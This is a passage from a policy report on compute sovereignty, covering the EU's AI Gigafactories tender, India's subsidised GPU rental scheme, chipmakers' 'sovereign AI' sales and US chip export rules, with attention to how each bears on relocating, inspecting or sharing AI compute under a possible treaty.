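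Most of the EU's money is also uncertain. The Union would contribute up to €5 billion across all seven projects, and member states would at least match it, which gives the headline figure of €10 billion. Only about €1 billion of the EU's share comes from the current budget. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the rest depends on the next long-term budget, which member states have yet to agree. The expansion from 220,000 H100-equivalents at opening to 600,000 depends on the same money, so only the initial 220,000 are firm.

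Even with full funding, companies would pay for most of each site. The EU may contribute no more than 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a large site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion. A €5 billion site could receive at most €850 million from the EU, even if it spent its entire budget on computing equipment.

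The regulation allowed EuroHPC to spend this money in two ways. It could help buy the equipment and own a corresponding share for at least five years, or it could commit to buying computing time. The 2026 call uses only the second method. Public authorities will make regular payments for five years, starting when a site is ready to operate. The companies must raise the construction money themselves, although a guaranteed public customer should make borrowing easier.

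### Who may own and run a site

A consortium of companies, public bodies and investors will own each gigafactory. The consortium must appoint an organisation as coordinator to lead the project and represent it in dealings with EuroHPC. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU and be under European control. EuroHPC interprets control broadly, so a foreign investor with a minority of the shares could still have control through a veto, influence over the board, or commercial and financial ties.

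Other members of the consortium may come from a list of countries that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. The regulation allows restrictions on outside companies whose participation would threaten the Union's security or autonomy. In principle, these restrictions do not apply to companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement on gigafactories. An American cloud company could therefore own a minority stake in a site and help get it running, but it could not lead the consortium.

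The requirement for the "hosting entity", the company that runs the site, is looser. The regulation says it must be established in a member state but, unlike in its definition of the coordinator, does not mention European ownership. The tender partly compensates by requiring that qualified staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity perform critical services inside the EU, and that one or both organisations keep control of system administration. Bidders must also explain how they would protect the site from foreign laws that could give outsiders access.

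These safeguards differ in strength. A bid is ineligible if the site is outside the EU or the coordinator is under foreign control. EuroHPC will assess most of the other protections, including those on data and subcontractors, when it scores the bids. A bid with a weak plan for these may therefore lose points without being automatically excluded.

A public governance body will also oversee each gigafactory. Its members will come from the Commission and the countries that helped to fund the site. The consortium will run the site day to day but will need the body's approval for a change of ownership, a significant change of purpose or an access agreement with a foreign customer that raises security concerns.

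EuroHPC expects some consortia to rely on "anchor customers", which rent a large part of a site, making it commercially viable. These customers may be American cloud companies, and the services they sell from their part of the site may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. US authorities could therefore still use the CLOUD Act to demand data that an American company held there, even though the site was in Europe and a European firm led the consortium.

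EAIF (2026), a European AI association, had argued in a March letter that publicly funded capacity should not go to the large cloud providers whose dominance the programme is meant to counter. It wanted the rules to reserve capacity for European users, especially start-ups, smaller companies and research institutions, and require prior approval before any went to others. EuroHPC adopted only part of this. The gigafactory must screen all end users, including those who come through an American cloud provider, but the tender lets such a provider rent space.

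The exemption may be necessary to build at this scale, because private investors must provide most of the money and need to know that someone will rent the chips. The tender calls for consortia to win more European customers over time, but a site could serve mainly foreign companies in its early years.

### Who gets the computing time

The EU and the member states receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. The regulation reserves the EU's time for users in member states and in countries associated with certain EU programmes, such as the research programme Horizon Europe. This time is free for public bodies, for companies doing certain EU-funded research, and for innovation projects at small and growing firms. The consortium sells the remaining time commercially and may accept customers from any country, subject to screening.

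EuroHPC may also hold a competition for European projects that develop advanced open models and give the winners free computing time. Public authorities across Europe could use the results. Europe would then have some models of its own to run if a foreign supplier cut it off.

The public share might still be awkward to use for training a leading model. At a large site, 60% of the initial public time is for tools for building and training models, and 40% is for ready-made AI services. At a medium site the split is even. Public jobs will run alongside those of commercial customers. Governments will have a guaranteed number of hours, but if one needs a large block of chips at once for a training run, the consortium only has to provide it on a "best-efforts basis".

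### Cross-border sites and the competition to host

A gigafactory may span several member states, with one site in each. A single consortium must run the sites as one system, linked by very fast connections, and at least one site must reach full size. For example, a project with 75,000 chips in one country and 50,000 in another would qualify as large-scale.

EuroHPC divides the EU's money equally between two full-sized sites. If only one site is full-sized, it divides the money in proportion to the number of chips at each. A large-scale project that opened with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another would receive €160 million for the first site and €40 million for the second.

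National funding mostly stays in the country that provides it, so a government can support the programme without agreeing to pay for chips abroad. According to guidance that EuroHPC JU issued before the call, a government's pledge covers only a site on its own territory, even when that site is part of a cross-border project. If no bid from its territory wins, the government owes nothing, though it may choose to buy computing time at a gigafactory elsewhere.

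Interest in hosting was very high at first. An informal call that closed in June 2025 drew 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the Commission's *Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories* (2025). That is more than eight proposed sites for each of the seven projects now planned. The expressions were not binding, so they were a better guide to interest than to available funding.

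The field was much smaller when governments had to make commitments. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing time together. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as participants for the four medium-scale projects, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for the three large-scale ones. The other eight are listed only as "contributing" countries, apparently with smaller roles.

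EuroHPC JU expects the seven projects to reach at least seven countries (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). If each project had a single site in a different country, three of the ten participants would have no site. Cross-border projects could give some of them a smaller one.

Several governments want the chips in their own countries. France promised to buy €100 million of computing capacity from a project "on French soil". In Spain, the national and Catalan governments have joined a consortium with the bank Santander, the construction group ACS, the telecoms company Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The Czech state has promised to invest if České Radiokomunikace wins with its plan to expand a data centre near Prague.

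Governments cannot choose the winners, however. Independent experts will evaluate the bids, an accredited financial institution will examine the business plans, and EuroHPC's governing board will make the awards. Under the earlier guidance, a government may not limit its pledge to projects that stay within its borders, because that would give it some control over which companies receive public money.

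### Dependence on American chips

The gigafactories will probably run on American processors. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the winning consortia can obtain hardware. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* describes the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. The letters also suit the chipmakers, which treat government programmes as a market.

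A manufacturer's letter of intent cannot bind the US government, which could still restrict chip exports. Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips remain American. By the categories in the Oxford study of compute sovereignty, the programme would strengthen Europe's position on territory and to some extent on ownership, but hardly at all on chip supply.

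EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software in operation within four years of opening, but European chips are optional. The tender encourages bidders to introduce them during the expansion if they are mature and competitive enough. This is probably realistic, since requiring them might leave the sites without enough suitable hardware. But it leaves the consortia dependent on American suppliers whenever they expand or replace their machines.

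### LUMI, a shared supercomputer in Finland

European governments have already paid for AI chips installed in another country. LUMI, a supercomputer in a former paper mill in the Finnish town of Kajaani, opened in 2022 with almost 12,000 AMD graphics processors. EuroHPC owns it, and CSC, a computing centre owned by the Finnish state and Finnish universities and colleges, runs it. The EU paid about half the cost, and Finland and a group of partner countries paid the rest. The partners include Norway, Iceland and Switzerland, which are not in the EU.

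The members divide the computing time much as they divide the cost. EuroHPC allocates about half to users across Europe, and the countries share the other half according to their contributions. Each country distributes its own portion. Swedish researchers, for instance, can apply through a Swedish body, so Finland does not decide which Swedish projects get time on a machine that Sweden helped buy.

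This arrangement removed much of the risk of hosting abroad. The partners had a guaranteed share of the machine, which belonged to a European body rather than Finland. They also kept their own national supercomputers, so they would have lost only part of their capacity in a dispute with Finland. Most of LUMI's work is research that its users intend to publish, so secrecy matters less than it would for military or commercial projects. Kajaani also offered cheap hydroelectric power, a cool climate and an industrial building with a strong grid connection, which few partners could have matched at home for the same money.

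Above all, LUMI's partners had little reason to fear that Finland would seize a research computer, since it belongs to the EU and cooperates closely with its Nordic neighbours. China would not trust Canada in this way under Plan A. LUMI is therefore good evidence that friendly governments will share a site abroad, but weak evidence that rivals would.

The gigafactories differ from LUMI in ways that make governments more protective. Private consortia will own the machines, and the sites are meant to support whole industries, public administrations and possibly sensitive research. Countries also hope for far more jobs and investment. Ten are competing to host a gigafactory of their own, whereas LUMI's partners accepted a share of one machine in Finland.

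### Relocation, inspection and sharing under the EU's rules

The regulation requires a gigafactory to be in a member state, so the EU could not use this programme to put chips in Switzerland or Mongolia. The public governance body can approve a "relocation of critical assets outside the Union", which suggests that some equipment could be moved. Moving a whole site would conflict with the location requirement, and EU governments would almost certainly have to amend the regulation first.

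That obstacle is serious but temporary. The framework contracts last six and a half years, including construction, and bind only the sites that win public support. Governments could place their next generation of chips elsewhere once the contracts end, but they would still have to explain to voters why they had spent billions on European independence and then moved its main asset abroad.

Relocation within the Union is much easier. The regulation treats the EU as a single territory for many purposes, so Estonia could buy computing time in Finland without undermining the programme's idea of sovereignty. Even so, sites in at least seven countries would spread compute more widely than those who favour concentrating it would like.

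The rules pose fewer problems for in-place inspection. EuroHPC will require a technical audit before a site opens, and the operator must submit a yearly audit report on how the EU's computing time is used. The governance body will monitor what kinds of users have access. These checks focus on service, ownership and customers rather than the size of training runs, but inspectors could add to them without moving any chips.

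The data rules would hinder foreign inspections. Records of a site's core activities, including logs and automatic reports from its machines, must stay in the EU and be inaccessible to countries that are ineligible for the programme. An inspector would need these records to check how the chips had been used, but a Chinese auditor could not examine them at a Spanish gigafactory unless the EU made an exception. Oxford's method of checking sealed records might fit the rules better, but the mutually verified data centre would probably have to be in the EU so that the records never left.

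An exception for treaty inspections would not contradict the purpose of the rules, because much of the tender's wording is about "unauthorised" access and foreign laws that apply without Europe's consent, and the EU would have consented to these inspections. Some member states might still refuse, especially if a gigafactory handled defence-related research, which the tender allows under stricter security. Commercial customers might be just as reluctant, because a competitor's government could learn how they trained their models.

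Capacity sharing is the easiest demand to reconcile with the programme, which already provides for it. Member states without a gigafactory can buy computing time, and some non-EU countries can get access through association with EU programmes or a cooperation agreement. The regulation also gives the EU's Court of Justice authority over disputes about hosting agreements. Critics of Plan A objected, among other things, that it didn't establish in advance who would settle disagreements.

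However, the EU has only limited computing time to offer. Companies will pay for most of each site and sell most of its capacity, so any time promised to outside countries would have to come from the public share or from extra purchases. This could provide access for a few friendly countries, but a "CERN for AI", in which governments trained models together, would need much more. It might also need firm control of a whole site for months, which the current contracts do not give the public buyers.

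## India's AI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's main programme for artificial intelligence. According to *IndiaAI Compute Capacity*, an entry in the OECD's policy database, the cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a target of at least 10,000 AI chips and a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time). The five-year budget also pays for datasets, training courses and start-up finance.

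India subsidises chip rentals from private companies, mostly for small users, whereas the EU wants consortia to build a few very large sites. India's approach was quicker to start, but it leaves the state with little hardware of its own.

### How the rental scheme works

In August 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited companies to offer chips for rent. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the first round. Nineteen companies applied and ten passed a technical assessment. The ministry then compared their prices for each type of chip, approved the lowest bidder first, and let the others join if they matched its price. Approval lasts 36 months, and the two sides can agree to add another 12.

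Approved companies buy and install the chips, then connect their systems to a government website called the IndiaAI Compute Portal. Start-ups, small businesses, universities, students and public agencies apply there for computing time. The mission pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill.

E2E Networks, one of the first ten companies, offered eight H100s on a monthly reservation for ₹1,192 an hour, or about ₹858,000 for thirty days. With the full subsidy, a start-up would pay ₹515,000 of this and the mission would pay ₹343,000, but E2E would still own the chips.

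Officials usually advertise a price of ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to a parliamentary question, says the lowest bids averaged ₹115 an hour, which a 40% subsidy would reduce to ₹69, close to the advertised price. But ₹65 is an average over very different chips. According to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*, a monthly reservation in the first round cost ₹30 an hour for Nvidia's small L4 chip and ₹149 for an H100. A company training a large model on H100s would therefore have paid about ₹89 an hour per chip after the subsidy.

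There is also reason to be cautious about the official discounts. MeitY lists E2E's monthly price for eight H100s as 88% below the market price, but the market price it gives for eight is almost 23 times the market price it gives for one.

### Approved chips and installed chips

Officials and news reports have given several totals for the mission's chips, and they do not all count the same thing.

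| Date | Chips | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 10,000 or more | The original target |
| January 2025 | 18,693 | Chips that the first ten companies were to supply |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Approved chips after two rounds |
| June 2025 | About 17,300 | Installed chips |
| 6 March 2026 | About 62,000 | An official's figure for India |
| 25 March 2026 | 38,231 | "Onboarded" chips, according to a minister in parliament |

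Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that, by a review meeting on 16 June 2025, companies had installed about half of the approved chips they had committed to install. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reports that E2E said all 1,256 of its chips were available, while Yotta Data Services had installed half of its share, and Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none.

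Much of this gap was ordinary delay. Jio and CtrlS said they had until 7 August to install their chips, and the second round's approvals were only a few weeks old. The later official totals are harder to interpret because they count "onboarded" chips, which may not all be running.

Abhishek Singh, the senior MeitY official who then led the mission, gave the figure of 62,000 in remarks reported by Priyadarshini (2026) in *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*. Less than three weeks later, Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, told parliament that the mission had onboarded 38,231 chips, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). In February the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Moment* (2026). Singh's figure, about 24,000 higher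 than Prasada's, probably included chips that companies had yet to deliver.

Singh estimated that India would need at least 100,000 to 200,000 chips if 100–200 million people began to use AI services, and said the government was preparing incentives for private investors to supply some of them. Some reports also describe 200,000 chips as a government goal, which is a stronger claim than Singh made.

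The expansion has taken longer than Vaishnaw suggested. In October 2026, an official described a new round for 10,000 chips as still to come, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

These totals count physical chips, whereas the EU's tender counts H100-equivalents. The difference was probably modest in the first round, because H100s and the newer H200s made up about 77% of the chips, but it will grow as companies install newer models. Yotta proposed 17,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in the fourth round, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. The EU's formula counts the slightly older B200 as about three H100s, so Yotta's offer alone might provide more computing power than all the chips onboarded by March 2026.

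### Indian models and unused chips

The mission has selected 20 proposals for Indian AI models. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which can handle text, images, speech and other material, and eight for small language models. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) lists results including language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam AI, a speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released models for several Indian languages. Applicants keep the intellectual property.

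Sarvam received the largest early allocation, 4,096 H100s. Yotta supplied the chips and was testing most of them at its Navi Mumbai data centre in mid-2025. Outlook Business cites a report that developers of models like Sarvam's receive a 100% subsidy for their computing, but it also puts Sarvam's subsidy at ₹98.68 crore on a project costing ₹246.71 crore, or 40%. Both figures could be right if Sarvam received the rest in another form, such as equity investment, which MeitY's call for proposals also offered.

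India could run these models if a foreign supplier cut off access, though it is unclear how well they would replace the foreign ones. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, says many Indian models beat leading international systems "across multiple parameters", but does not name the tests in its release.

By March 2026 the mission had also approved 190 smaller projects, including 78 from government bodies and 76 from start-ups and small businesses. Most of the others came from universities, researchers and students. By August it had approved 237 projects and a total of 9.3 million chip-hours for them.

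The 38,231 onboarded chips could supply that much computing in just over ten days. The figure probably leaves out most of the time that model developers use, because Sarvam's chips alone would use as many hours in about three months. Still, demand is lower than the government hoped. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

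Bidders in the fourth round worried that rising costs and short contracts would make large investments hard to sustain. In response, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance from the winning bidders in the new round and pass it on to Indian users as they apply. It will probably also encourage approved companies to sell computing time to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices.

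Buying in advance moves much of the risk of low demand from the companies to the state. An official illustrated the plan with prices of ₹57 and ₹168 an hour for two types of chip. At those prices, 10,000 chips running constantly for five years would cost between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore, or roughly 25% to 70% of the mission's original budget. The EU will also pay for gigafactory time over five years, but it does not yet know whether enough Europeans will use it.

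### Why India wants its own compute

High prices were an early reason for the mission. In 2024, renting AI chips in India cost an estimated twice as much as in countries with many chips, according to The Pioneer's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers*. Few universities or young companies could pay that. India also hosts only a small share of the world's data centre capacity, though it generates nearly a fifth of the world's data, according to Digital Watch's *New plan outlines how India will democratise AI infrastructure*.

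A draft data centre policy that MeitY published in 2020 already linked domestic data centres to India's digital sovereignty and to a planned data protection law that would have kept some data in the country. The law that parliament passed in 2023 instead lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts the destination. However, rules issued in 2025 allow the government to make the largest data handlers keep specified data in India.

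The government presents AI models trained on Indian data and languages as a form of self-reliance, and recognises chip supply as a weakness. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, an official summary, says GPUs "are primarily manufactured in one country". It does not name the country, but Taiwan fits best.

The rental scheme does not reduce this dependence, because American companies designed every major chip on the first price list. India is trying to build a chip industry through a separate programme. Its largest project is a Tata Electronics factory in Gujarat costing ₹91,526 crore, almost nine times the AI mission's budget. The factory will make chips with 28-nanometre or older technology, while Nvidia's H100 needs a much more advanced process. It therefore could not replace Nvidia's supply of AI chips, though it could help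 Indian industry in many other ways.

Some of the mission's computing may also depend on a foreign operator. The first price list includes Amazon's Inferentia and Trainium chips, which the Indian company Locuz offered under the same product names that Amazon's cloud uses, so Locuz was probably reselling time on Amazon's machines. Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reports that several bidders in the second round were partners of Amazon, Oracle or Google's cloud business. Buying those services through an Indian company would not remove the American claim to jurisdiction over the operator.

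India has also ordered a public supercomputer for a government data centre in Delhi. It should perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, the machine would match about 1,100 H100s. The state would have more control over it than over the rented chips, but it is far too small to replace them.

American companies are building on a larger scale in India. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists a $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam and an $8.3 billion Amazon data centre in Maharashtra. The government describes both as strengthening India's AI infrastructure, so it evidently wants more compute in the country whether or not Indian companies own it.

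### Shared access at the New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain. Access to AI was one of its main subjects, and India, Egypt and Kenya co-chaired a working group on it. The group's aims included treating AI resources as "global public goods" and building "distributed AI infrastructure" through international cooperation.

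"Distributed" suggests nearly the opposite of concentrating compute, because the working group wanted more countries to have the means to build AI. The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology* quotes an article co-written by Kavita Bhatia, the mission's chief operating officer, which argues that developing countries need wider access to compute to turn from "AI takers" into "AI makers". On this view, being able to use foreign models is not enough if a country has no means of training its own.

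The summit produced few firm obligations. Its declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, recognises the importance of affordable access to AI resources and promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty". It also takes note of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Neither document requires a country to give another a fixed number of chips or computing hours.

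India also joined Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains led by the United States, the leading chip power (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It did so even though the American delegation at India's AI Impact Summit rejected global governance of AI. Membership may help India obtain chips, but it could make China less willing to accept India as a neutral host.

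### India's record on unequal treaties

India's nuclear diplomacy is better evidence of what India might accept than the summit's general language. India has never signed the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty allows the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 to keep them, while other members must give them up and accept inspections. Indian governments have long called this division discriminatory.

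In 1996 India also rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, although the treaty bans test explosions by all members equally. Indian diplomats objected that this would preserve the nuclear powers' lead, because those countries had not agreed to disarm by a fixed date and could keep improving their weapons without explosions.

Yet India has accepted intrusive inspection on other terms. It was an original member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for all its members. India declared a stockpile in 1997 and destroyed it under international supervision by 2009. Under a nuclear agreement negotiated with the United States between 2005 and 2008, it separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to international inspectors. In return, other countries resumed nuclear trade with India.

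India has not said how it would apply these precedents to AI chips, but its record suggests that it objects more to having permanently lower status than other countries than to being inspected. It also suggests that India will open civilian facilities to inspectors in exchange for technology it needs.

### Relocation, inspection and exclusion

Moving the mission's chips abroad would contradict the government's aim of building capacity at home. Its practical commitments are weaker than that aim, because private companies own most of the chips and their approvals last only three or four years. The government could let the approvals expire without closing a state project, though the new five-year purchases would commit it to the programme for longer. Even if only future capacity went abroad, India would give up the local data centres it has worked to attract.

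Inspecting data centres in India would conflict less with the mission's stated aims than hosting its compute abroad. Most users are public bodies, start-ups and researchers, and the mission's portal could give inspectors an initial list of sites and customers. India might declare these data centres civilian and keep military ones closed to inspectors, as it did with its nuclear facilities. Inspectors could not then rule out forbidden training at the closed sites, so inspections would be less useful for a treaty that had to account for every large group of chips.

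The terms attached to inspection could be a bigger obstacle. Plan A offers most countries observer status, which resembles the two-class division that India rejected in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A share of the wealth and access to AI models might soften the objection, but India would still be what Bhatia calls an "AI taker".

MIRI's draft would apply its training limits to everyone, but India could raise the same objection it made to the test ban. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, a training run on Sarvam's 4,096 chips would reach the threshold for oversight in about 40 minutes and the prohibited level in less than three days. India could not train models beyond that level, while American and Chinese companies would keep the more advanced ones they already had. Indian negotiators would probably ask for access to those models or a share in any later research.

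Capacity sharing fits India's position best, since its officials have called for wider access and its companies have spare chips. The plan to sell computing time worldwide is a step toward such sharing, but it would not guarantee another country's access, because an official described foreign sales as a way to keep providers profitable until demand in India rises.

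## Chipmakers' sovereign AI sales and United States export policy

The European and Indian programmes will both run mostly on American-designed chips, so they depend on what American companies want to sell and where the US government lets them sell it. Nvidia, the largest seller, encourages every country to build its own AI data centres. The US government also wants other countries to use American technology, but it has tried to limit who can buy or rent the chips. In January 2025 it announced caps on exports to most of the world, but dropped them four months later. In November 2026 it introduced narrower rules, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries.

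### Nvidia's argument for national AI

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that every country needs to own the production of its own intelligence, because a nation's data hold its culture, history and common sense. At Davos in January 2026 he compared AI with electricity and roads, and advised every country to build it as part of its infrastructure.

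Culture is a good reason for a country to have its own models, but not for keeping the chips at home. Sarvam could have trained its Indian models in a rented data centre in Finland, as long as it kept the data and the weights. The comparison with electricity doesn't show that the chips must be at home either, since many countries import power from neighbours they trust.

A domestic site matters more to a government that fears being cut off. Nvidia defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. A country could meet that definition while buying every processor from Nvidia, so the kind of ownership Huang describes only partly protects it from being cut off.

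Sales have still grown quickly. In August 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that sovereign AI would bring in more than $20 billion in the financial year ending January 2026. She later put the year's total at over $30 billion, more than three times the previous year's and about 14% of the company's revenue. She expected the business to grow at least as fast as the wider AI market, because countries would eventually spend on AI in proportion to the size of their economies.

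The $30 billion is better read as sales to non-American companies with national ambitions than as spending on national programmes, since most of it probably did not come from governments. Nvidia counts sales to private cloud and telecoms companies as sovereign. Kress said the main customers were in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands is probably on the list because of Nebius, an Amsterdam cloud company whose largest contracts are with Microsoft and Meta. If so, some "sovereign" chips mainly serve American companies, and some may be in the United States.

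The sum is also small compared with Nvidia's other business. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

### Deals in South Korea, Germany and France

| Deal | Buyer | Chips | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia in South Korea | Government | Up to 50,000 | A national computing centre and Korean cloud companies |
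| Nvidia in South Korea | Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver | About 210,000 in total | The four companies |
| Nvidia in Germany | Deutsche Telekom | Up to 10,000 | Deutsche Telekom |
| AMD in France | EuroHPC and three countries | Speed announced, not a chip count | A French public research body |

Nvidia announced the Korean deal in October 2025, during a summit of Pacific leaders in Gyeongju. It covers more than 260,000 chips, less than a fifth of them for the government. Samsung, SK and Hyundai planned to use about 50,000 each, largely in manufacturing, robotics and vehicles, and the internet company Naver planned to add 60,000. If all the chips matched Nvidia's B200, they would equal roughly 780,000 H100s under the EU's formula, more than the combined minimum size of all seven European gigafactories after expansion.

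Korean companies wanted the chips but were less willing to accept the government's terms for the national computing centre. The science ministry twice invited bids to build it in 2025, and nobody applied. Public bodies would have held 51% of the venture and could have made the private partners buy them out later. After the ministry cut the public stake to below 30% and dropped the buyout clause, a group led by Samsung SDS applied.

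South Korea also has bargaining power. SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-speed memory that AI chips need, so Nvidia depends on Korean factories as well. Few other buyers have this leverage.

The German project is smaller and almost entirely commercial. Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion "industrial AI cloud" in November 2025 and opened it in Munich three months later. Telekom runs the site, the German company SAP supplies software, and customers can keep their data in Germany. The state did not order the chips, although it and its development bank own more than a quarter of Telekom. In the terms used by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, Germany gained computing capacity on its own territory and a German-owned operator, but it still depends on a foreign chipmaker.

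AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, also seeks government customers. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in August 2025 that it was discussing more than 40 sovereign projects. One firm order is for Alice Recoque, a supercomputer that AMD and the French manufacturer Eviden are supplying to a site south of Paris. It should perform more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second in the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use, and the project will cost about €554 million. EuroHPC will own the supercomputer. The EU is paying part of the cost, and France, the Netherlands and Greece are sharing the rest.

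AMD therefore sells the same word, "sovereign", to countries that share a machine. It also supplied LUMI's chips.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, could buy freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most countries were in the third group, and each faced a cap on its imports.

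The cap limited total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,832. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on security and export controls could double that limit.

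Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps if they met security standards and kept most of their chips in approved places. An American company had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the eighteen allies, and no more than 7% in any one capped country. An American company with a million H100s, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 70,000 in a capped country such as Poland.

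That was more than Poland's entire national cap. The framework therefore made it easier for a capped country to host chips run by an American company than chips run by a local one, and the cap would first have constrained governments that wanted their own operator.

The reaction was hostile, including among allies. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the unrestricted list. The European Commission expressed concern and argued that letting the whole EU buy American chips without limits was in America's own interest. Four of the ten countries now in the gigafactory competition (Czechia, Greece, Poland and Portugal) would have faced caps. A single full-size gigafactory would have exceeded each one's basic allowance unless the operator had separate approval. Switzerland, often suggested as a neutral host, was also capped.

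Nvidia and Microsoft also objected to the rule. Nvidia called it misguided and said it would weaken America's competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that countries subject to the caps would turn to China for AI infrastructure, although Microsoft was one of the companies best placed to get around the caps.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The announcement did not formally repeal the framework. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest rules, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the administration promised a replacement but left companies unsure which parts of the old system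 still applied. The administration removed most of the framework from the regulations only in November 2026.

The framework is the closest any government has come to the international concentration of AI compute that the June 2025 verification paper favoured. It would have kept most of the largest companies' chips in the United States and a few allied countries. But it is a poor test of whether states would accept concentration as part of a treaty, because Washington imposed the limits without negotiating them, kept the largest share of compute for itself, and did not guarantee other countries the use of that share. Countries subject to the caps objected to unequal treatment, much as India did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

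### Exporting the whole system

In place of the caps, the Trump administration has tried to get other countries to buy American AI technology. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers. Each package must include chips and data centre equipment, systems for preparing data, AI models, security measures and applications for a particular use, such as health care or farming.

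Companies must also name the countries they want to sell to and explain who will build, own and operate the data centres. The government can then support the packages it chooses with loans, loan guarantees, investment or diplomatic help. The order's stated aim is to extend American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

A buyer can own its data centre under the programme, which fits the soft version of sovereignty that Continental Currents attributes to the administration. But a buyer of the full package would depend on American suppliers at every level, including for models like those Washington cut off in June 2026.

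The administration made this offer while rejecting international control of AI. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy and central control would stop countries from benefiting from AI, and that they could keep their independence by adopting American technology quickly. He had told the UN Security Council much the same in September 2025. The United States still endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

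The speech is evidence that the administration would oppose MIRI's proposed agency and any other body with authority over American data centres. It is weaker evidence against an agreement between two governments, such as the one between Washington and Beijing with which Plan A would begin, because a president who dislikes international agencies could still sign one. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons, so the administration does not object to every form of verification.

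### The licensing rules of 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, made three notable changes in 2026. The first, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), came out on 15 January and loosened a restriction by letting officials consider sales of some older chips to China, such as the H200, case by case. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could ship no more than half as many to China as they sold to American customers.

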